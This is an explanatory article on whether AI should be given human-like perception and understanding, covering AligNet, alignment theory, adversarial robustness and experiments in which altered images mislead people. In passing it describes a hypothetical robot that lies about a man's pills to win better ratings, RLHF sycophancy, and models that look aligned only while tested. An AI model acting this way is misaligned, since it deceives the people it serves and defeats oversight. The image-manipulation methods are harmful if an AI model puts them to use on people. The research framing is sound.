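# Should AI systems be taught human ways of seeing and understanding? Usefulness against risk

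## What does it mean for a machine to see and understand as people do?

Engineers can train an AI system to sort the world as people sort it and to predict what people think and want. Some researchers have proposed going further and giving machines something like human feelings. Whether any of this is wise is a question in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A system with human-like concepts may make fewer bizarre mistakes and follow instructions better, but one that predicts people well may also be better at deceiving them. Arguments about these effects easily go wrong because "seeing and understanding as people do" covers several abilities, and a system can have some without the others.

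### The odd one out

Perception is the easiest of these abilities to measure. Psychologists use the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes giving this task to people and to vision models, which are AI systems that take images as input. Shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both people and models pick the cake. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

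A vision model represents each image as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Similar things lie close together in that space, so a sheep is much nearer to another sheep than to a cake. Researchers can use these representations to compute which of three images is the odd one out. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) calculate the dot product of each pair of representations by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The pair with the largest dot product stays together, and the remaining image is the odd one out.

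A made-up example shows how a model can pick the cat as the odd one out. Its representation has only two coordinates, one for how much the thing looks like a furry mammal and one for the colour of the background. The fox is at (1, 3), the starfish at (0, 3) and the cat at (1, 0). The dot product is 9 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat, so the model picks the cat. Tripling the first coordinate and dividing the second by three moves the fox to (3, 1), the starfish to (0, 1) and the cat to (3, 0). Fox and cat now score 9, and fox and starfish score 1, so the model picks the starfish. The pictures are the same in both cases, and even the first model had the information that the cat is furry, but it gave the background more weight.

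Researchers can't read coordinates off a person in this way, so they infer people's representations from their choices. Mahner and colleagues define the similarity of two objects as the probability that a participant keeps them together, across many different third objects. They took 4.7 million human choices among pictures of 1,854 objects and fitted a map that predicts those choices, with each object scored on a few dozen dimensions. Then they treated VGG-16, an older image classifier, as another participant and fitted a second map to its choices. The human map had 68 dimensions and the network's had 70. Two experts labelled each dimension as mainly about meaning (food-related, say), mainly visual (round, green, stringy), or a mix of both. Meaning clearly dominated the human map, while a much larger share of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same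 pattern.

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, here a machine and people, judge the same things to be similar. It is separate from skill. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), larger models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were better at labelling pictures but did not consistently come closer to human similarity judgements. The training objective affected alignment more than size or architecture did, and larger, more varied training data improved it substantially. Systems can also produce the same behaviour by different means, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* with two sorting algorithms that work quite differently but return the same sorted list. Systems with similar representations can also behave differently.

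"As people do" also suggests that people agree more than they do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a retraining method called AligNet, reports human choices on triplets drawn from broadly different categories. The participants agreed with one another only about 62% of the time. Vision models that had not been retrained matched the majority choice in 36% to 57% of cases, compared with a third for random guessing. The weakest had therefore learned almost nothing about how people group things at this level (one placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background), while the best was not far below the level of agreement among people. Culture adds more variation. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages,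 in which words for numbers and kinship aligned well and words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less. Anyone who trains a machine to see as people do therefore has to choose which people to model it on.

Sometimes humans have no way of seeing worth copying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose intuitive grasp of proteins far exceeds any person's.

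### Perceiving, knowing and caring

Suppose an elderly man lives alone with a robot that makes his coffee. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues use coffee-making to show what a robot has to learn from its user, often without being told, such as the brand and flavour, which way up the cup goes, and how far it stands from obstacles. A robot that represents all this divides the kitchen into roughly the same kinds of things as the man does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) call this match *Concept Alignment*, which is also the title of their paper. But the robot may still be unable to predict him. If he says he is fine without a second cup, it puts the pot away, though any visitor could tell he was being polite.

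Without the camera and the arm, the system might be just a program that reads his messages and shopping orders. It learns that he accepts a second cup after his daughter has rung, and that he will drink decaf as long as nobody mentions the doctor. The program could not tell a cup from a saucer by sight, but it has a human model, meaning whatever in a system lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. If it makes its predictions by inferring what he believes, wants and feels, it also has theory of mind. Working out from a short message that he is lonely is cognitive empathy, which means knowing what another person feels. The program need not be moved by his loneliness to do this, and a fraudster could use the prediction as easily as a nurse could.

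Being moved by what another feels is affective empathy, and a crude machine version of it takes very little understanding. Engineers could give the robot a penalty that rises whenever its microphone picks up crying, so that it acts to make the crying stop. That robot would hurry over with coffee when a film on television turned sad. It would have a motive that resembles sympathy and almost no information about what was wrong. (Whether it would feel anything is a further question. A motive, in this sense, is just whatever steers the behaviour.)

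Real systems also show a gap between knowing about people and perceiving like them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues gave their picture triplets to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle both text and images. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision models, but fell well short of the vision models that the team had retrained on human-like judgements. Exposure to so much human writing had given them little advantage in sorting pictures the way people do, though Google has since replaced both models and newer ones may do better.

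Evidence that a machine has one ability is not evidence that it has another. Learning to group a cat with a fox teaches a vision model nothing about loneliness, and writing a good letter of condolence does not show that a chatbot cares about anyone.

### Values, approval and oversight

A program that could trick a man into drinking decaf still needs a way to decide whether it should. Value alignment means that a machine acts on what people value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, stresses that people hold several values at once, that these compete and change, and that person and machine adapt to each other over repeated rounds. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what a person values depends on the concepts they use, so a machine that uses different concepts can watch someone's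 behaviour and draw the wrong conclusion about what they wanted.

Many developers train AI systems on human approval, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a system's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the system towards answers that the second model scores highly. The second model is itself a human model, since it predicts human approval. It predicts what looks good to a rater with limited time, which can differ from what the rater would want after thinking it over or checking the facts. One result is sycophancy, where the system tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

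Oversight is people's ability to check what a system does and why, and to correct it. Watching outputs is only part of this, because a model can look aligned during a limited test without staying that way afterwards, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues point out. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to get harder as systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, and plan to use AI systems to help with the checking.

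### Where the danger could come from

Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify severe harms from AI partly by who, if anyone, intends them. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny despite having the information that they are wrong. "Knowingly" here also covers bias instilled by training, so the category includes more than systems pursuing their own aims, the worry that dominates arguments about human models. Shah and colleagues set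 aside a fourth group, harms that arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault, because these often call for new norms or institutions.

In the old man's kitchen, an honest error would be the robot pouring coffee into the cup where he keeps his hearing aids. Misuse would be a salesman buying the record of his moods and calling on the evening he is loneliest to sell him a worthless insurance policy. This is manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. A system with aims of its own could also manipulate him. If the robot learned from the man's ratings, and reminders about his pills always lowered its score, it might start telling him that he had already taken them. It would be using what it knows about him to please him and get better ratings.

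Teaching a robot to sort cups and hearing aids better mostly reduces honest mistakes. Giving it a model of people also reduces mistakes, since it can then notice the polite refusal, but the salesman wants that same model, and it makes the lie about the pills work. Giving the system human-like motives is a bet on what its aims will be. The hope is that it would mind deceiving a person, but the worry is that human motives also include spite and ambition.

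How much each of these matters depends on the stakes. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. If they are right, human-like perception could prevent many everyday accidents but do little about the worst outcomes, which depend more on a system's goals and its knowledge of people.

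### Why the question has changed

In 2019 it was still reasonable to ask whether advanced AI should contain models of humans at all. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant did so in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which called for more work on systems without them. They wrote that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seemed much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers chose text, and a language model learns by predicting what comes next in what people wrote. Keeping track of who wants what and who believes what helps it predict how a quarrel in a novel or a complaint to a landlord continues, so training favours a human model even if nobody set out to build one. Training on human approval adds a reason to predict what raters like.

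It is still unclear which of these abilities to strengthen, which to withhold, and what would be lost by doing so. One proposal for withholding them is STEM AI, a powerful system confined to science, mathematics and engineering and kept from learning about people. Its builders would have to do without much of the material that today's general systems learn from. Removing knowledge of people after training would also be difficult. Shah and colleagues, writing about dangerous capabilities in general, say that removing a capability from a trained model has so far proved technically elusive, and warn that it may damage too many good uses to be practical. Knowledge of people clearly has both good and harmful uses, since an assistant would need to recognize an old man's confusion either to help him with it or to exploit it.

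Researchers have opposite intuitions about these choices. For Lampinen and Greff, teaching models to organise the visual world as people do is a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant describe their intuition that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

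## Does human-like perception make vision systems more reliable?

A vision system can be unreliable in several ways. It may need thousands of labelled pictures to learn a category that a person learns from one or two. It may do well on the kind of photograph it was trained on but badly on photographs that differ a little, a problem called distribution shift. It may also misread a picture that someone has altered to fool it. Retraining models to group things as people do has helped them learn from few examples and cope with distribution shift. The evidence on deliberately altered pictures is much weaker, and it suggests that relying on shape matters more than being human-like overall.

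### How AligNet retrains a model

Most studies in this area compare existing models, so it is hard to tell whether the better ones are better because they are more human-like or for some other reason. AligNet is more informative because Muttenthaler and colleagues changed how models group things and then retested the same models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in November that *Nature* had published the work.

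People organise what they know in levels. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* gives the example of levels running from "pet dog" up to "animal". Vision models do fairly well at the lower levels, where they place similar breeds of dog close together, but worse at the higher ones, where a dog and a fish belong together as animals although they look very different. AligNet is meant to add the higher levels without damaging the lower ones.

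People could not sort enough pictures, because ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images contains some 350 quadrillion possible triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements and used it to produce as many more as they wanted.

The teacher began as SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The team froze its weights and put a small adapter on its output. SigLIP turns each picture into a list x of 1,152 numbers, and the adapter turns that list into a new one, x' = Wx + b, where W is a square table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, both learned. The change of weights that paired the fox with the cat in the made-up example is a very simple W.

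The team trained the adapter using the THINGS judgements, the odd-one-out choices from 12,340 participants that Mahner and colleagues used to build their human map. Each choice shows which picture a participant rejected but not how close the decision was, so the team fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how likely people were to give each of the three possible answers. The adapter then learned to reproduce those probabilities.

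The teacher's probabilities come from its similarity scores. Suppose fox and cat score 2, fox and starfish 1, and starfish and cat 0. Raising e (about 2.72) to each of these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives the probability that the teacher picks the starfish (67%), the cat (24%) or the fox (9%) as the odd one out. If people would split 50–40–10 on this triplet, training pushes the adapter towards a less confident answer. Training also penalises any W that differs greatly from a plain rescaling, to protect the fine distinctions SigLIP already makes well. With the adapter, agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. People disagree among themselves, so even a very good predictor would reach only about 66.7%.

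Next, the team grouped ImageNet pictures into clusters by their position in the teacher's space. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to compute probabilities for each triplet. Larger sets of triplets brought no further improvement.

Finally, they fine-tuned other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The students included image classifiers, a captioning model and models trained only on images. Another penalty kept each student's weights close to their starting values.

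### What the retraining changed

The student models learned from the teacher model's imitation of human choices, not from the choices themselves. To check the result against people, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset called Levels, in which 473 participants judged three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets mix broadly different categories, fine triplets contain three pictures from a single category, and class-boundary triplets have two pictures from one category and a third from another.

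The coarse triplets showed the largest gains. Models that had matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time matched it 66% to 69% of the time after retraining, which is higher than the 62% agreement among people. This is possible because the majority vote cancels out individual quirks, so a model that predicts the typical answer can match the majority more often than a typical person does. On fine triplets, most models had scored between 46% and 58%, and the retrained models scored 59% to 63%, against 66% for people. On class boundaries, most classifiers and image-and-text models were already close to the human level, since their original training had taught them to find roughly these boundaries.

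The retrained models also tended to be unsure about the same triplets as people. The team took a participant's response time as a sign of uncertainty, and measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three answers. On coarse triplets, the original models' uncertainty barely correlated with human response times (−0.01 to 0.18). After retraining, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. A system that is unsure where people hesitate could pass those cases to a person. But people who answer slowly may still be right, and a model that copies human hesitation will also copy human confidence when people are confidently wrong.

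AligNet trains models to agree with people, so the more interesting results are on ordinary machine-learning tests. In one-shot classification, where a model gets a single labelled example of each category, performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten collections of pictures of things like birds, flowers and scenes. One of the models trained on pictures alone did 2.7 times as well on pets as it had before AligNet training. Performance also improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test distribution shift by drawing the training and test pictures from different subgroups of the same category. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify and people mostly don't, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

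A better arrangement of the upper levels would explain these gains. One labelled lizard is a much better example of "animal" if the model places lizards near other animals than if it places them near plants. But the teacher is a strong model, and a student might gain from copying it even without the human adjustment. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these two explanations. Muttenthaler and colleagues do show that the human adjustment affected grouping. When an AligNet model and a comparison model without the alignment disagreed, every participant in a follow-up study sided more often with AligNet.

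The method also gives each picture a fixed place, whereas people judge similarity differently depending on the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a canoe, a horse-drawn cart and a dog. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When the reference is a picture of a deer, people treat the canoe as the odd one out because the cart comes with a horse. Born and colleagues let the reference picture change the weight of each direction in the space, which improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, with gains even for models that had already been through AligNet. They tested only how well the models predict human choices, so it remains open whether context would make a vision system more reliable.

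### Teaching over a noisy line

Why should agreeing with people help a machine learn from a few examples? Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, offer a mathematical answer. (They also regard shared representations as a precursor to shared values, but the theory is about the cost of teaching.)

Suppose Alice has seen a tapir and must describe it to Bob, who hasn't, using only comparisons such as "it is closer to a pig than to a lamp". Each comparison gives Bob one bit of information, which lets him rule out part of the space where the tapir might be. If they judge all similarities alike, the number of comparisons Bob needs grows at least in proportion to d log n, where d is the number of dimensions in that space and n is the number of objects they both know. For 1,000 objects in 10 dimensions, that is on the order of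 100 comparisons.

Now suppose Bob's sense of similarity differs from Alice's. If the tapir's place in his space is closer to the lamp than to the pig, her answer sends him the wrong way. Let e be the share of comparisons on which they disagree. Bob is then in the position of someone on a bad telephone line that turns a share e of the yeses into noes and the reverse. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, meaning the most useful information that each answer can carry:

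C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) measures how unpredictable the errors are. At e = 0.1 it is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469, which leaves a capacity of 0.531 bits per answer. Alice therefore needs at least 1/0.531, or about 1.9, answers to convey what one answer would if they agreed perfectly.

| Share of comparisons on which they disagree | Capacity of each answer, in bits | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect agreement |
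| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

At e = 0.5, Alice's answers are no better than coin tosses to Bob, and he learns nothing. Above 0.5, her answers become useful again. If he knows that 90% of them are reversed in his space, he can flip every one and be right 90% of the time. Ease of teaching should therefore form a U when plotted against alignment, with high and low alignment both better than the middle.

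The proof has a gap. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that a learner nearer to either end of the U needs fewer comparisons, but they derive only a lower bound on the number each learner needs. A learner with a lower bound may still need more comparisons in practice. (Their Definition 3.6 also mistakenly prints an equals sign for disagreement, but the proof uses the correct version.) The telephone line is an idealisation too, because it flips answers at random, while real disagreements follow patterns. A model that groups by background gets the same kind of comparison wrong every time, so asking more questions of that kind would not average out the errors.

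### The U-shaped curve in real models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths took 491 existing vision models and compared them with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned new categories from between 1 and 80 examples, and how well it coped with unusual pictures. The most aligned models did best on every test. The least aligned models usually came second, ahead of those in the middle. Averages for groups of five models, using one of three measures of alignment, show the pattern:

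| Test pictures | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural photographs that fool most models (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and the like (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps are large, but they come from only five models per group and don't account for some models being better overall. With a different measure of alignment, the top group's score on ImageNet-A falls to 44.6%. The correlation between performance on these pictures and a model's distance from average alignment was only about 0.11 to 0.24 after correcting for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The link was stronger for learning from a single example, where alignment accounted for about 20% of the differences between models.

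The curve in the data also differs slightly from the one in the theory. The theory puts the low point where teacher and learner disagree on half of all comparisons, while the statistical test puts it at the average alignment of the 491 models, which need not be the same point. The left arm of the U may partly reflect how particular models were trained. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and high few-shot performance, and it seems more likely that their training gave them good representations that differ from human ones than that anything was flipping human answers.

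Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from little data and generalising well. The BEiT models are good evidence that it isn't necessary. It is harder to show that alignment is often sufficient by comparing finished models, and AligNet's before-and-after gains are better evidence for that. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also think that raising alignment from low to middling could do harm. This remains untested, and AligNet doesn't rule it out because its student models ended up close to the human level.

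The benefit also depends on the subject matter. Alignment, which the team had measured on pictures of everyday things, predicted few-shot learning less well for greyscale pictures of clothes and least well for handwritten digits. They argue that in fields such as drug design, a model should match physical laws rather than people's ideas about them.

### When someone alters the picture

ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs, but nobody made them to defeat a particular model. An attacker can do much more damage by changing a picture's colour values slightly, often too little for people to notice, so that a model calls a dog a lorry. These changes don't fool people, so models that see more like people might plausibly resist them too.

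In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) checked this on 118 models. They used 106 tests of three kinds. Neural tests compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, behavioural tests compare its answers with people's, and engineering tests include recognising distorted pictures. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, limiting the change to each colour value to a quarter, a half or one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

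Average alignment was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the differences between models. The average behavioural score explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relation to resistance under the stronger ones. On many individual behavioural tests, models with more human-like answers tended to be easier to fool once the attack got stronger.

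Tests of shape against texture were the exception. These use pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always go by the outline, while many vision models go by the texture. Models that went by the outline were clearly harder to fool, even under the strongest attack. (In their conclusion, Hoak and colleagues describe these tests as measuring a preference for texture, but the tests with conflicting cues award points for choosing shape.) Some strong correlations will arise by chance across 106 tests and three attack strengths, but two separately published sets of shape tests gave the same result. A plausible explanation is that tiny changes to many pixels can disrupt a fine texture much more easily than they can the outline of a whole animal.

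Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated how well some brain-like models resist attacks. They had to drop seven models whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. Attacks of this kind often follow a model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer, and in these models the gradients were altered or hidden. An attack can fail for lack of usable gradients even if the model is easy to fool by other means.

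### Getting a model to use shape

How much a model relies on shape depends partly on what its training rewards. Discriminative training rewards a model for labeling a picture correctly, and a patch of fur may be enough to get "cat" right. Generative training rewards a model for telling which pictures are likely to occur, and a picture of a teapot shape covered in cat fur is unlikely. Earlier comparisons of the two kinds of training usually used models that also differed in design, size and data.

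Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed this problem by training one design with varying mixtures of the two objectives. They rely on the fact that the log-probability of a picture x together with its label y splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part, the probability of the label given the picture, is the discriminative objective, and the second is the generative one. The number α sets the balance between them, from 0 (purely discriminative training) to 1 (purely generative).

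In all six comparisons with people, the most human-like model was a mixture. The best α was about 0.3 for attending to the same parts of a picture as people, about 0.8 for being unsure about the same pictures, and mostly 0.5 to 0.6 for the rest. When shape and texture conflicted, the best mixtures classified pictures by shape about 70% of the time, much more often than two standard classifiers did but less often than people, who do so about 96% of the time.

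Part of this "sweet spot" is to be expected, because a purely generative model gets no training in categories and was bound to do badly on tests that involved naming things. The team left it out of one analysis of shape for that reason. The other end is more informative, because adding some generative training to an ordinary classifier, with the design held constant, made it more human-like in every comparison. Together with the AutoAttack results, this suggests a way to make models harder to fool, but none of the six comparisons involved an attacker. Chang Ortega and colleagues themselves warn that human-likeness does not guarantee safety or robustness and can bring human errors and biases with it.

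### Robust models that disagree with people

Developers already have a more direct defence called adversarial training, in which they attack the model and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The resulting models share something with human vision, since pictures designed to change their answers can sometimes change what people see as well. One might hope that these robust models also draw the lines between categories where people do.

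Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with pictures designed to make robust models disagree. They paired off four of the best models and used an image generator to search for pictures that one model would confidently label, say, a lion and the other a container ship. Limiting the search to images the generator could produce made the results look like objects rather than static. Sixty people chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each one.

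People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice among the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Each of the four models, judged on the pictures made to target it, matched people 49% to 51% of the time, which is chance. Each picture targeted two models that disagreed about it, and participants could choose only between those two answers, so every choice matched exactly one of the two models. The average across all four models therefore had to be about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one model was closer to people than the others, but none was, even on pictures where all ten participants agreed.

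A fairer test is to show the same pictures to models that played no part in making them. Seventeen more robust models agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of judgements, compared with a human ceiling of about 86% to 88%. Normal variation between individuals alone doesn't explain the gap, because two people agreed with each other 81% of the time on average, while a model and a person agreed only 67% of the time. Among the 17, the models that scored higher on robustness were no closer to people's judgements.

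Reznik and colleagues attribute this gap to the limits of adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when someone changes a real photograph by a tiny amount (at most 4 steps out of 255 for these models). The training provides no direct guidance about pictures that differ more from real photographs, and the generator searched among those. Since these pictures are odd by design, the gap does not show how often robust models and people would disagree about ordinary photographs. The study tests whether robustness makes models more human-like, so it does not contradict AligNet, where human-likeness contributes to robustness. But it does mean that a good robustness score cannot replace a direct comparison with people.

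### Failing on the same pictures

A model can be as accurate as people and still fail on different pictures. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two systems are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%.

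In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied this measure and a second one, how often two systems give the same wrong answer, to pictures with blur, noise, low contrast and other distortions. Blur settings can't be compared directly with noise settings, so they sorted the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy. They left out the most extreme distortions, where people were only guessing.

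Which models made the most human-like errors depended on how distorted the picture was. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks, an older design that builds up from small patches, were closer to people than vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of a picture. Under severe distortion, the transformers were closer, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and for one kind of noise. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most human-like across the whole range, but no model was nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other. Only four people took part in each condition, but the results are enough to show that testing a model on mildly degraded pictures is little help in predicting how it will fail in thick fog.

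Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on texture. Texture and shape usually indicate the same answer in a mildly degraded picture, so the networks seem human-like, but they have little information left to use once the fine detail is gone. If so, the attacks exploit the same weakness, and relying more on shape could help with both degraded pictures and attacks.

Whether a vision system should fail on the same images as people depends on its use. Drivers can anticipate when a self-driving car will have trouble if it struggles in the same conditions they do. But a model that gives a second reading of X-rays is more useful if its errors differ from the doctor's. If a doctor and a model each miss 10% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 1% of tumours. If the model has learned to miss exactly the tumours that the doctor misses, they will both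 miss 10%, so the second reading will find no additional tumours.

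## Can a model of human perception be used to mislead people?

An attacker can use a vision model's gradients to find changes to a picture that will fool it, but nobody can measure the gradients of a human brain. A model that responds to pictures as people do could stand in for the brain. The attacker would search for a small change that switches the model's answer from cat to dog, then test whether the altered picture also misleads people. If it does, making models more like human vision also makes them better tools for misleading people.

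A change too faint for people to notice can swing a model's answer because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that nudging any one of them moves a model's "dog" score by 0.0001. Nudging every value in the direction that raises the score then adds about 15, while random nudges of the same size mostly cancel out and usually shift it by less than 0.1. It is less obvious that human vision has such weak spots, or that a model could find them.

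### A glimpse and a longer look

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The team had altered some of the pictures to fool ten neural networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. The changes (32 on the 0–255 scale for pixel values) were large enough to notice on a screen, but someone with plenty of time would generally still have named the picture correctly.

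People made more mistakes on the altered pictures. Any disturbance might make a glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same alterations upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse when the alteration was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and puts the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also had people choose between cat and dog for pictures that showed neither, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the targeted animal more often than chance, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

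A deception that works only in such a short glimpse has few uses, so Veerabadran and colleagues ran three experiments without a time limit, each with about 390 people. Participants compared two altered versions of the same picture. In one experiment they might see two omelettes, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to pick the more cat-like one. Even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the predicted picture more often than chance, but only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The alterations had the intended effect 85.3% of the time on a network not used to make the pictures. When people had to name a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

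Researchers had already disagreed about how similarly people and networks interpret images designed to fool machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that the agreement was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. It fell to near chance when the study controlled for the choice of pictures and of possible answers. The omelette experiment answers part of this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. It doesn't rule out that they were picking up a superficial hint of cat, which would still be an influence, though a much weaker one than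 seeing a cat.

### Steering what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to alter pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest alterations in the main range, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations were aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The method also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media (55%). Alterations made with an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect.

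Gaziv and colleagues kept these alterations small by limiting the total change to a picture, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues limited the change to each colour value. Spread evenly, the total allowance comes to about 20 steps out of 255 for every value, ten times the faintest change in the omelette experiment, but the search could concentrate it wherever it had most effect. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people recognising a picture, and blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same allowance, didn't steer them towards that animal. The networks had therefore found unusually efficient changes, but these could still be visible. If the alteration adds enough of a dog's features, a viewer who answers "dog" may be describing what is now in the picture. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their participants were fooled, because people who had more time to look generally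 weren't. The longest viewing time that Gaziv and colleagues tried was 0.8 seconds, so it is hard to say how much of their effect is deception.

The experiment supports, up to a point, the argument that a more human-like model is a better tool. The networks differed only in how much adversarial training they had received. Steering was most efficient with a moderate amount and slightly less efficient with the heaviest. These robust networks still see very differently from people, as their disagreements with people over lions and container ships showed. Reznik and colleagues point out that alterations can carry over from model to person even when the two correspond only partly. An attacker therefore needs a model that shares some of our sensitivities, even if it is wrong about much else.

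Reliance on shape may be one of the sensitivities that matter. Veerabadran and colleagues made alterations with a convolutional network and with a transformer that relied somewhat more on shape. People clearly tended to find the transformer's version more like the target when they were shown one of each, but when the team tested the two kinds of alteration separately, the difference was too small to be sure of. Reliance on shape also made models harder to fool in the AutoAttack tests, so the same change could protect a model and make it more useful for fooling people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest measuring how human-like a model is by how strongly its alterations sway people. By that measure, a more human-like model is by definition a better tool for misleading people. None of these experiments used a model retrained on human similarity judgements, as AligNet's students were, so it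 is unknown whether that kind of retraining would add to the effect.

Later work studies the brain and individual people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares robust and ordinary networks as models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, mostly using changes too faint for people to notice. It acknowledges that how such targeted noise affects real brain responses is unknown. The work on individuals is more directly relevant to deception and to the question of whose perception a model copies.

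### Teaching with altered pictures

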